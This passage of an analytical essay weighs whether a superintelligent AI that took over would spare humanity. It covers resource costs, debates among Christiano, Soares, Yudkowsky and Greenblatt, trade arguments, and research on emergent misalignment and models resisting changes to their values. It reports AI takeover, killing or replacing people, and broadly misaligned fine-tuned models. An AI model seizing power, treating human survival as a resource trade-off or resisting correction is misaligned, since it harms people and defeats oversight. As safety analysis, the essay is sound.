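| Only the light that strikes Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 seconds |
| A hole that follows Earth, in a shell at half Earth's distance | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 29 minutes |
| A band along Earth's whole path, if the Sun were a point | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | Nearly 4 hours |
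| The same band at half Earth's distance, with the real Sun | 0.5 percent | 17 days |

The AI could recover most of these losses with a second layer of collectors farther out, since nearly all the light passing through the hole would miss Earth. Yudkowsky's number is therefore the least the AI could give up, and with a crude design it could lose ten million times as much.

### Why delay may cost more than sunlight

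Even half a percent of the Sun's output is very little to an AI that expects to spread through the universe. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates how much of the universe anything leaving Earth could ever reach. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, even light that left today would never reach galaxies now more than 16.5 billion light years away. That limit moves inwards, relative to the galaxies, by about one light year every year, so the volume within reach shrinks each year by about 3 parts in 16.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. About three of the 20 billion galaxies within reach move out of reach every year.

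Ord estimates that all the stars within reach together give off about 10²⁰ times as much light as the Sun. In the long run, an AI that left people the Sun forever would lose no more energy than if it had delayed its expansion by a few thousandths of a second. The Sun matters much more at the start, when it is the only star the AI has and any lost energy could delay its first probes. So keeping Earth habitable would probably set the AI back mainly by delaying the start of its expansion.

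At Ord's rate, a month's delay would lose the AI one part in 60 billion of the resources it could have reached. Christiano guesses that killing humans would gain an AI between one trillionth and one billionth more resources, equivalent to avoiding a delay of two days to five years. He thinks keeping Earth livable would slow the AI by closer to a month than a year. Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, says the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year, and that the AI would lose well under one billionth of its resources.

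Neither of them derives the one-month figure, but a rough calculation gives a similar delay. It allows each person 100,000 watts, a thousand times what a human body uses, to grow food under lamps and cool a sealed shelter. Eight billion people would then need 8 × 10¹⁴ watts, or 40 times the world's present power use. By the time world power use had doubled ten times, waste heat would make large parts of Earth too hot for people, and the shelters would take about 4 percent of the AI's power. Giving up that share would set back an industry that reinvested everything by about three weeks if it doubled every year, or by less than two days if it doubled every month. Building the shelters would add to the delay.

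The conclusion would hold even if the true delay were a thousand times longer, because a delay of about 80 years would still lose the AI only one part in 60 million. Ord finds that waiting a million years would lose about 0.02 percent of the reachable galaxies. He argues that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster by even one part in 5 billion. He is writing about human civilisation, but the same would be true of an AI. If it spent a few extra years improving its probes, it might be able to protect people during that time without launching any later.

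These proportions are nearly the same for any probe speed of at least 2 percent of the speed of light. They depend on the accelerating expansion of space, which Ord describes as well supported but not settled.

### Cheaper ways to keep people

An AI could keep people alive without preserving Earth. Greenblatt expects that preserving Earth would take the most resources of any option, though probably still under one billionth of what the AI has. The AI would use less if it boiled the oceans, destroyed the biosphere and kept people in a shelter. Uploading everyone would take even less, perhaps one trillionth of its resources or under.

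An AI that cared slightly about humans would have a reason to choose the option that satisfied it and used the fewest resources, and that option would depend on what it cared about. If it valued human minds but not human bodies or forests, it might scan everyone and dismantle the planet. People who didn't consent to this and wouldn't accept it on reflection would be dead by Greenblatt's definition, even though the AI had used resources for what it regarded as their survival.

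### When a small cost is small enough

Let *c* be the share of its eventual resources that an AI gives up by keeping people alive. Let *w* be the value it places on their survival, where all those resources are worth 1. An AI that values resources linearly will keep people alive if *w* is greater than *c*.

For an indifferent AI, *w* is zero, so it would not give up any resources to keep humans alive. Yudkowsky makes this point with the Arnault comparison. He says that Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted to, but that whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and very little on his wealth. He adds that if somebody could make an AI want people to live, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. All human bodies together use 800 billion watts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

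An AI that cares even slightly about humans would very likely keep them alive, because doing so takes so few of its resources. If the share needed, *c*, is one part in 60 billion, and the share the AI is willing to give, *w*, is one in a billion, it would give 60 times as much as people need.

However, the AI's care for humans has to be measured against everything else it could have. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it uses. It would lose 8 billion units by killing everyone, and the commenter expects this to be enough to make it slow its expansion. But by Ord's figures at least 10²¹ stars are within reach, so the AI would lose at least 17 billion stars, or 17 trillion units, by waiting a month. It would give up only eight million stars to save humanity, so it wouldn't wait that long. Its *w*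 is less than one part in 100 trillion.

Several people in the discussion of *The Sun is big* objected to using Arnault as the example, because he gives money away. One put his donations at around $100 million, more than a million times the $77 in the example. Another replied that Arnault chooses which causes he gives to, and that a superintelligence might find many other recipients as deserving as humans, such as earlier generations of AI.

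An AI would have to give up more if it recognised other claims besides humanity's. If it recognised a million claims, and each required as many resources as humanity's, it would give up a million times *c*, which is still less than 0.002 percent of its resources. One commenter thought it mattered that people would be asking to keep something they already had. That might persuade an AI with some respect for existing arrangements, but an indifferent AI would lose the same amount of sunlight whether it regarded that sunlight as a gift or as somebody's property.

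*c* could also be zero, if the AI had no use for the last bit of sunlight. Yudkowsky doubts this. He argues that a company whose AI was content with one solar panel in the woods would consider it a failure and build another AI. He also expects an AI with a hundred wants to have at least one that a little more energy would always help satisfy. He compares this to the chess engine Stockfish, which fights for every pawn because this is part of its general search for winning positions.

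A commenter replied with the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo was trained to win, regardless of the margin. When it was sure to win late in a game, it often played careless moves and won by the smallest possible margin. Programs trained to win by as much as possible play more aggressively. So a very capable system needn't take everything available if its goal doesn't reward the surplus.

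An AI with one insatiable want among many would fall in between. If that want made up a thousandth of what the AI valued, and its other wants were already satisfied, a month's delay would matter only a thousandth as much to it as to an AI that always wanted more. Even very slight care for people could then outweigh the delay. By Yudkowsky's argument, the AI has a reason to take the last of the sunlight, but that reason may be very weak.

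### An impatient AI

How much the AI would lose by waiting a month depends heavily on how it values time. If it valued everything 10 percent less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce the value of all it hoped to gain by about 0.8 percent. It would then spare people only if it gave their survival a weight of more than about one in 125.

An AI could act this way without being naturally impatient. If it thought it had a 1 percent chance of losing control each year until its probes launched, delaying the launch by a month would raise its overall risk of losing control by nearly a tenth of a percentage point.

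Greenblatt replies that an impatient AI is less likely to take over, because a takeover takes time and much of what the AI wanted might have lost its value by the end. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, for instance, a reward five years away is worth only 62 percent as much as the same reward today. An impatient AI would also be more willing to accept a deal with people that benefited it immediately.

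His reply is weaker for an AI that is only mildly impatient. At a discount rate of about a thousandth of a percent a year, such an AI would lose almost nothing by waiting five years to take over. Yet it would lose about one part in a million from a month's delay, which is 60,000 times what an AI that cared only about how many galaxies it reached would lose. The mildly impatient AI might well take over, and it would then need a *w* of more than one in a million to spare people. That is still very little care, but far more than the estimates for a patient AI require.

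### A race between AIs

An AI could lose even more by protecting humans if it had a competitor. Two equally powerful AIs might divide space in proportion to the size of their industries. If only one of them slowed down for a month to protect people, it would get a smaller share.

| How often each industry doubles | Share left to the AI that slowed down |
|---|---|
| Every year | 49 percent |
| Every month | 33 percent |
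| Every week | Less than 5 percent |

Each AI had expected to get half of the universe. Even in the mildest case, the one that slowed down has lost more than 1 percent of the universe, which is hundreds of millions of times what it would have lost from the same delay without a rival. Christiano worries most about this kind of conflict. If the winner took everything, a lead of a few days could be worth half the universe.

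The AIs would avoid nearly all of this loss if they slowed down together. Neither would fall behind the other, and each would give up only one part in 60 billion of its share. Greenblatt therefore considers a race dangerous only if the AIs can't coordinate. If both cared slightly about people, they would have a good reason to try, but each would need a way to check that the other was keeping to the agreement. An AI that didn't care about people at all would gain nothing by joining unless the others made it worthwhile. Greenblatt notes that if even some of the AIs want rapid industrial growth, it will happen unless the rest reach an agreement with them or fight them.

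If one AI quickly gained a decisive advantage, as Soares expects, there would be little room for a race. Christiano thinks views like MIRI's also imply that protecting Earth would delay an AI by hours or days, not a month. On those assumptions, an AI would give up less by sparing people than it would on Christiano's own, and their survival would depend almost entirely on whether the AI gave it any weight at all.

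### Priorities too small to act on

An AI might care enough about people to spare them, yet never act on it. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never do a good job on extremely small priorities unrelated to their other work, however few resources those priorities need. Deciding what to do and arranging for someone to do it can take more effort than the priority is worth. Christiano estimates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. A single meeting to decide how humanity should spend it could cost more than $100.

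A superintelligence would be in a different position, because the work of deciding doesn't grow in proportion to the resources at stake. A trillionth of the stars in reach is at least a billion stars, which would easily provide enough resources to think about what to do with eight billion people. Greenblatt also thinks an AI might be better than human organisations at handling small tasks like this during a huge industrial expansion. He considers it plausible but unlikely that an AI would be slightly motivated to keep people alive, know this about itself, and still fail to do it.

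The AI would have to act early, though. People would need shelter or a cooler planet long before it had its billion stars, while its industry was still mostly on Earth and had many more urgent uses for its machines. If it waited a few years to decide whether to save people, they might all be dead by then.

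## Whether an AI would care about humans enough to pay

A patient AI could probably keep humanity alive by giving up less than a billionth of its eventual resources, so even a very weak wish for people to survive would make that worthwhile. Christiano thinks an unaligned AI might well have such a wish. Soares expects such an AI to care, if it cares at all, about something that only resembles people, and he doubts that this would save us.

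Christiano and Soares argued about this in comments on two of Soares's posts, *But why would the AI kill us?* and *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Christiano accepts the claim in the second title, that an AI won't value other minds as we might hope unless somebody makes it do so. But he doesn't think it follows that an AI whose values we wouldn't admire would care so little about people that it would use them for their atoms.

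### Christiano's case for slight care

Christiano uses "kindness" narrowly, to mean spending some of one's resources on helping weaker agents that already exist to get what they want. Somebody who only likes the look of cows in a field isn't kind to cows in this sense, because they might like cow-shaped ornaments even better.

Humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone can study, and Christiano thinks that together they would give much more than a millionth of their resources to whatever weak creatures existed. By his figures, that is over $100 million a year. He also thinks most societies would give more than a trillionth to many stranger causes, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Anyone who is confident that an AI wouldn't give humans a trillionth has to believe it would be a million times less kind than humans are.

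He thinks training is more likely to give an AI many preferences, most of them weak, than a single goal. Each preference would be another chance for the AI to be somewhat kind. Suppose it has 1,000 weak preferences, each with a 0.1 percent chance of being kind. If the chances are independent, the AI has about a 63 percent chance of having at least one kind preference. If all the preferences come from the same source, so that either all of them are kind or none are, the chance is only 0.1 percent.

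People would also be hard for an AI to overlook, because they created it, interacted with it throughout its training, and for a while looked like important actors in the world. Christiano sees many ways a mind with that history could end up caring slightly about them.

He thinks selection would do almost nothing to remove such a weak preference. If an AI gave up a billionth of its growth for people, it would be less than one part in 10 million smaller than its rivals after they had doubled in size 100 times. Selection would be much stronger during a race on Earth, when protecting people could take a few percent of an AI's power.

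### Whether human kindness was a fluke

Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from a series of about ten accidents. For example, as Christiano summarises him in the discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, our ancestors needed to trade favours, weren't clever enough to keep exact track of those favours or their relatives, and understood other people by feeling what they felt. Yudkowsky concludes that aliens might have a 5 percent chance of being kind and that AIs trained by present methods have almost none.

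Christiano thinks a long list of causes of kindness should lead us to expect kindness to be common. That depends on how the causes combine. Suppose there are ten, and an intelligent species has an independent, even chance of having each one. If kindness requires all ten, only one species in 1,024 will be kind. If any one is enough, all but one in 1,024 will be. Christiano reads the list in roughly the second way, as separate influences that each add something, and he says nobody has argued that humans got an unusually favourable set.

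Christiano argues that any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would spare it, however kind the species was itself. He is answering the objection that people may ask about kindness only because they happen to be kind, just as a species that loved art might ask whether its machines would love art. Even if his answer is right, people still have only one example to go on, which is their own species.

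An AI's training could also favour kindness. Developers train language models to imitate people, reward them for being considerate, and put them in situations where treating people well helps them succeed. Yudkowsky expects the resulting drives to miss what the training aimed for, as the human tastes for sugar and sex missed what evolution selected for. Christiano replies that human kindness came from cruder pressures and has persisted after the conditions that produced it changed.

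Christiano found one opposing argument partly persuasive. Evolution shaped people while they were not very clever, and then had little time to reshape them. If it had kept selecting clever people for reproductive success, it might eventually have bred out their kindness. Developers, by contrast, keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. Christiano thinks this would remove the AI's kindness only if kindness got in the way of its tasks, but he agrees that enough training on such tasks would remove it.

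### What Soares doubts

In his replies under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares calls it "moderately likely" that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like people. But he claims that making an AI care even slightly about people themselves is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. The care has to last once the AI can do nearly anything and has thought hard about what it wants, and giving a goal a small weight doesn't make it any easier to specify.

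He also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He says he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish. But if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that eventually led the fish to learn the meaning of friendship, he would choose that instead. He argues that an agent may not satisfy a preference, even if doing so is cheap, when it could spend the same money on something it likes better.

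Christiano answers that if a normal person wanted to help some creatures and found that they hated the proposed help as much as being murdered, the person would try something else. He imagines a weaker alien species that can talk and has preferences about as consistent as ours. He argues that ordinary respect for the aliens' choices would be enough to stop people who wished them well from killing them all, even without a theory of what the aliens would want if they were wiser.

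Soares describes a less obvious harm, in which the creatures might agree to every step but reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start, like teenagers who could permanently commit themselves to their current philosophies. He asks how an AI would satisfy a baby's preferences, and whether it would let the baby grow up.

Another participant asked why an AI that worried about such mistakes wouldn't just leave people alone. This is a good reply on the question of survival, because most of Soares's examples are about how well people would live. But some kinds of help would be lethal. In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that grants every human wish within a small limit on energy and matter, and so ends humanity as soon as one person wishes for that.

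By the end of the exchange, Soares thought it slightly more likely that a misaligned AI would keep people and warp them in some direction it preferred. He thought Christiano's argument might support a probability of at least 1 in 1,000 for this.

### When an AI prefers a substitute

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether an AI would care about something human, whether it would care about the people now alive, and whether it would still care about them after revising its values. Christiano and Soares are fairly close on the first question, but much further apart on whether this kind of caring would protect anyone in particular.

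Suppose an AI values lively minds but doesn't care whose they are. If it can build a new mind that it values twice as much as a living person, using the same resources that person needs, it does better by replacing everyone. Devoting a larger share of the universe to lively minds wouldn't save the people already here, because the AI would still prefer to use even the last of that share for the minds it valued more.

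| What the AI values | Share of resources it will spend | What happens to people now alive |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing human | None | They die if it wants what they live on |
| Lively minds, whoever they are | Half | They die if it can build minds it prefers |
| The people now alive | A billionth | They survive if sparing them takes less than that |

So what an AI cares about may matter more than how much it cares. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a case like the one in the second row. They think that an AI that liked fascinating things could almost always use the same matter and energy to make something more fascinating than people. If it valued people as part of its history, it might keep only a record of how their atoms had been arranged.

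A commenter on Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research thinks that if an AI took over with some concern for humans left from training, it would almost always create crude simulated people who praised its work all day, which would take fewer resources than keeping real people alive. The commenter gives about a 1 percent chance that care acquired in training would save real people. Greenblatt thinks it about 85 percent likely that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep real people alive, though his figure also counts motives that come from trade.

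Altered people are another kind of substitute. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even people who love nature might rid it of mosquitoes that kill children and parasites that cause agony, if they could. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humanity would probably want to change it to suit its other preferences. An AI might also count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not forecasts.

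If an AI replaced humanity with an improved copy, Soares wouldn't count that as survival. So he and Christiano could expect the same events and still disagree about whether everyone had died.

Substitutes are less of a threat if the AI cares about particular individuals, as parents do when they wouldn't exchange their child for a more talented one. An AI might acquire this kind of attachment because developers train it to help whoever is using it. But the same training could teach it to value signs of satisfaction, which it could produce in greater numbers without any people. An AI that valued variety might also want to keep a few humans, even if it already had trillions of new minds.

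Greenblatt thinks an AI is unlikely to want to harm or rewire the people now alive, partly because on reflection it would probably endorse a preference less specific than one about them. If that is true of strange or hostile preferences, it should also be true of kind ones, which is a reason to doubt that an AI's care for particular people would last.

### Whether care would survive reflection

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doesn't expect kindness to last once an agent reflects on it. He compares it to people's attitude to gods. Someone in an earlier age might have found it strange that future humans would do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. People stopped thinking of gods as something to help because they learned more about the world, not because they became harsh. An AI might similarly decide that "existing", "agent" and "preference"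 were confused ideas. Habryka suspects that he might himself end up giving beings who were alive in 2022 no more consideration than beings who could have been alive instead.

The comparison with serving gods leaves out an important difference. People stopped serving gods when they stopped believing in them, but an AI could rethink what a preference is and still recognize that eight billion people don't want to die.

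Christiano points out that Habryka's view is a prediction about humans as much as about AIs. It implies that people who thought for long enough would give up nearly all their kindness towards existing creatures, which Christiano doesn't believe. Greenblatt agrees with Christiano, and expects most humans and most aliens to keep wanting to preserve anyone who would rather not stop existing.

Another participant argued that an AI that started with any kindness would steer its own development towards something it could still recognise as kind. Habryka replied that this process could horrify us without horrifying the AI. He gave the example of people who reason their way to believing that only pleasure and suffering matter. He finds that reasoning deeply horrifying, but they didn't.

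The danger to people depends a good deal on whether reflection would shrink an AI's care for them or redirect it. If an AI gave people a millionth of its resources and then lost 99 percent of its care, it would still give them one part in 100 million, which is 600 times the share a patient AI would lose from a month's delay. Shrinkage alone would therefore endanger people only if it destroyed almost all of the care. A change in what the AI cared about could be fatal at once, even if it cared just as strongly.

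### People and animals

Both sides appeal to the way humans treat animals. Christiano says we kill cows because it helps us achieve something else, and wouldn't kill them for an arbitrarily small benefit. One of his critics in the discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* loathes factory farming and would spend a large part of their own money to end it. This critic likes chickens and wishes them well, but "would not bat an eyelid" at a future without any.

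This is a serious problem for Christiano, because someone who is unusually kind to chickens still doesn't value the existence of chickens. But the critic hasn't said it would be all right to kill the living ones. A person with these views could let every chicken live out its life and never breed another. An AI with the same attitude to us might treat everyone well and prevent all births. Nobody would die violently, but humans would be gone within about 120 years. If people hadn't chosen this, it would count as extinction under Greenblatt's definition.

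Conservationists will often let individual animals die, or even kill some, as long as enough of the species remains. An AI that protected humanity in the same way might keep a small population in a reserve.

Farming shows that slight care for others fails to protect them when harming them brings a comparatively large benefit. People who would rather animals didn't suffer still pay for billions of them to be raised and killed, because they value the meat and eggs far more than a billionth of what they own. Farming is therefore a better guide to what an AI would do in a desperate race than to what it would do once it was secure and had almost nothing to gain from harming humans.

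Animals also can't tell people in much detail what they want. Humans could tell an AI clearly that they didn't want it to kill, edit or replace them. This would help only if the AI already gave some weight to their wishes, but such an AI would be less likely to misjudge what they wanted.

### How far a narrow fault spreads

Researchers can also test the values of existing models. One line of research began in 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. They used 6,000 requests for computer code, with answers that contained security flaws. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

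Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same result by training models on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They asked each model 44 questions and counted answers that showed intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When they asked a model trained on wrong car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice led to slightly more of these answers than obviously wrong advice.

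They also looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into millions of separate features. They found a "toxic persona" feature that was more active in every misaligned model they examined. Artificially strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

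Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced features like this one to human writing. In tests on four open models, strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with the features that affected misalignment, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

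This is evidence that a fault trained into a model in one area can spread to others. But the models seem to have moved from one familiar character towards another. They didn't lose one value at random and keep the rest, which is what happens in Yudkowsky's parable about boredom. A more capable AI that went wrong in the same way might be less like a paperclip maximiser than like a villain who cares what happens to people but wants the wrong things for them.

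The shift was also far from complete. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data with 168 questions on other subjects. The models gave misaligned answers 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent of the time, so most of their answers were acceptable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found large differences between questions. A fine-tuned model could score 99 out of 100 for harmlessness on one question and 73 on another.

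Zhang and colleagues also tried to teach a model bad financial advice without making its behaviour worse in general. They varied how quickly it learned at each stage of training, but no schedule taught the advice equally well and left the model's wider behaviour meaningfully better. They also trained a model on real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most heavily downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the highest-rated answers did too, to a lesser extent, so some of the damage may come from the model forgetting its earlier safety training rather than learning to be bad.

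### Repairs that may not last

Good behaviour can also spread. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment they had caused with insecure code. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that a roughly decent AI would be decent throughout.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *An Emergent Mirage*. They alternately trained a medium-sized model on bad and good financial advice. At first, about 40 good examples seemed to undo the effect of the bad advice, and the model then resisted a second round of it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round of bad advice affected the model again. The apparent change in values was partly a reaction to the length of the answers.

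Misalignment can also persist in situations that ordinary tests don't cover. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes. Twenty percent were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions. For example, it always answered normally when asked what to do about boredom on a road trip, but when the question was about a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned.

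They repeated the test with a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation, and measured how often GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers to general questions.

| Share of insecure code in the training data | Ordinary questions | Same questions, with instructions to answer in a code template |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | Below 0.4 percent | 22.3 percent |
| 90 percent | Below 0.4 percent | 25.0 percent |

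In a further experiment, they trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. Even after all 10,000, models that passed the usual tests could still misbehave when a question contained hints of code.

The fault here appears only in certain situations, but when it does, the model's behavior is much worse than anything in its training examples. A real chance to take over the world would be very unlike an ordinary safety test. A model could seem kind in every test but have learned to be kind only in situations that resemble those tests.

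### What models choose when asked

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure models' values directly. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 language models, in both orders, asked which state of the world the models would prefer, and told them to reply only "A" or "B". They then fitted a numerical score to each outcome, so that a larger difference between two scores predicted a more consistent choice.

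A single set of values predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models ranked outcomes in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in fewer than 1 percent of cases. In open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, they picked their highest-valued option more than 60 percent of the time. More capable models also had more similar values, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to the large amount of training text they share.

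The researchers calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. It also ranked the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans, which is a small step towards preferring a substitute for humans. But most of the more capable models strongly disfavoured outcomes that would give an AI power through physical force.

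The method can make a preference look firmer than it is. A model had to choose even if it had no view, and one that always answered "A" would look indifferent, because each pair was shown in both orders and its answers would cancel out. The figure of ten American lives for one Japanese life comes from curves fitted to GPT-4o's answers about many other choices, not from a direct question, and the model may deny such a bias if someone asks outright. The curves rise with the logarithm of the number of lives, so going from one life to two adds as much value as going from four billion to eight billion. It is hard to believe that a model would apply this as a policy to the whole of humanity, though the curves may summarise its answers well over the range the researchers tested.

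Even so, a model that trades lives at unequal rates puts a positive value on all of them. If the results are taken at face value, GPT-4o gave human life far more weight than Christiano's argument needs. It erred in how it compared one group with another, and nothing in the study suggests that it was indifferent to people in general. People might survive this kind of partial misalignment, provided that the AI didn't come to prefer something else to all of humanity.

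Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed, judging by how they rated futures in which their preferences had reversed. Mazeika and colleagues call this concerning but say it doesn't mean that current models actively resist correction. An AI that guarded its values would be harder for people to correct, but it would also have a reason to keep whatever kindness it had when it reflected on its values.

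### Why the experiments don't settle it

Soares's claim is about an AI that can do nearly anything and has thought hard about what it wants. These models answered questions about people, but they couldn't build minds they might like better, or revise their own values and then act on the result. Soares could accept every number above and still expect such an AI to end up being kind to something other than humans.

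Future training may also differ from how these models were trained. Developers rewarded them for treating people well, but a superintelligence might be trained for much longer on tasks where concern for people got in the way. Wang and colleagues found that rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, even though its only feedback was a score.

Researchers could test this by training a model to be kind, rewarding it for tasks that require unkindness, and measuring how much kindness remained. But they would have trouble measuring amounts as small as the ones that matter here. A preference with a weight of one in a billion affects a choice only when everything else is almost exactly equal, so it wouldn't show up in a few thousand answers. A model could therefore seem to have lost all concern for people and still care enough not to kill them.

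## Whether trade would give an AI a reason to spare humans

An AI that gave human survival no weight might still keep people alive in exchange for something, offered either by the people themselves or by somebody else who cared about them. A patient AI might give up very little by sparing humanity, perhaps one part in 60 billion of its eventual resources. But it would have to expect to gain from sparing people even after it had won. An earlier promise wouldn't be enough because, as *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* (from the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*) points out, nobody can punish a superintelligence for breaking its word.

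### Comparative advantage

The argument for ordinary trade comes from the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage. A country gains from trade even with a neighbour that is worse at making everything, because each can concentrate on what it is relatively good at. Yudkowsky illustrates this in his MIRI essay about sunlight with two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

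| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Hours to make 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Hours of work with trade | 25 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, and Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs. Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, and each ends up with the 30 buns and 30 hot dogs it wanted, with less work. If Freedonia is the AI and Sylvania is humanity, the AI would seem to lose something by killing its trading partner.

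However, the law assumes that both countries keep their land and go on existing, so it compares trade only with leaving the other country alone, not with conquest. Freedonia saves one hour by trading. If having Sylvania's fields would save it three hours, and seizing them would take one, Freedonia would save two hours by seizing them. Yudkowsky points out that Europeans didn't always do best by trading with Native Americans and leaving them their land, because the land could be worth more to the Europeans than anything its owners produced.

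The law of comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage either. It implies only that Sylvania will do at least as well by trading as it would have done alone. People who had lost their land would produce nothing alone, so even a wage of one crumb a day would count as a gain from trade. Yudkowsky says this is why horses could be sent to the glue factory after cars arrived, since their work wasn't always worth the hay they ate.

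Human workers would need much more power than artificial ones. Suppose the AI kept each person in a sealed shelter that used 100,000 watts, and could run an equally capable artificial worker on the 100 watts a human body uses. It could then run 1,000 artificial workers on the power needed for one person. If it left Earth as it is, each person's share of the sunlight the planet absorbs would be about 15 million watts, enough for 150,000 artificial workers. Soares adds that a capable enough AI could take a human body apart and use the same matter to build a better trading partner, or a machine that worked without getting anything in return.

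Ordinary trade could therefore protect people while an AI still needed their work, but probably not for long afterwards. The only thing people could offer that machines couldn't copy is being the original humans, and an indifferent AI would value that only if someone else wanted it.

### Selling humans to aliens

An AI that spread through space might eventually meet aliens, and some of them might care what happened to the species that built the AI. They could offer it matter or energy in return for living humans, or for brain scans they could use to bring people back.

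Soares takes this possibility fairly seriously in the comments on Matolcsi (2024), *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, a post on the forum LessWrong. If humans have any future after a takeover, he thinks it is more likely to come from a sale to aliens than from the more exotic kinds of trade the post is about. But he doesn't find this very comforting, because many kinds of buyer might want human minds and few of them would be friendly to us.

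The AI might also wait a very long time to find aliens to trade with. Matolcsi reasons that aliens who expand through space are probably at least 100 million light years away, since they would already have colonised Earth if they were common. An AI that expected to wait tens of millions of years would have an obvious reason to store scans of people rather than look after eight billion of them. Greenblatt would count anyone scanned against their will as dead.

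The AI would have more reason to spare humans if aliens would pay more for living people than for scans of them. Suppose the AI sees a one-in-1,000 chance of meeting a buyer who would pay a millionth of the AI's resources for living humans. The expected payment is a billionth of its resources, 60 times what it would lose by sparing them. But if the same buyer would pay 99.9 percent as much for scans, keeping people alive would add only a trillionth of its resources to the expected payment. That is less than the AI would lose by sparing them, so it would do better to scan everyone and use the planet.

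### Trade without contact

Some people hope that beings the AI could never meet would help humans through acausal trade, which is cooperation between parties who can't communicate but can predict each other. Each does something the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same.

The idea depends on a dispute about rational choice, which *On Functional Decision Theory* illustrates with a version of a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. A person may take one or both of two transparent boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if a reliable predictor expected the person to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. Under standard theories, the person should take both, since their contents are already fixed and together they always hold $1,000 more than the second box alone. Yet nearly everyone who takes only the second box leaves with $1 million, while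 most people who take both leave with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that taking only the second box is rational, because they judge a way of choosing by how well it serves the person who uses it.

An AI that reasoned like this might spare humanity because a distant civilisation had predicted that it would and rewarded it for doing so. The distant civilisation could be human. According to one interpretation of quantum mechanics, when an event has several possible outcomes, all of them happen, each in a separate branch of reality. In some branches, people might build a safe superintelligence and gain control of other stars. They could set aside some of those stars for whatever a misaligned AI wants, on condition that such AIs spare people in the branches where the AIs take over.

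Both sides could gain, because many people value extra resources less the more they have. They would give up a distant galaxy, which they hardly needed, to save Earth in a branch where humanity had lost. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would accept if the galaxy held more material for paperclips than the AI lost by sparing Earth. In the comments, Matolcsi compares this to insurance, with young civilisations agreeing, before they know whether they will succeed, that the lucky ones will rescue the others.

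Soares helped develop the decision theory behind this idea, but he denies that it would make an AI generous. An AI that used the theory would cooperate only if doing so got it more of what it wanted.

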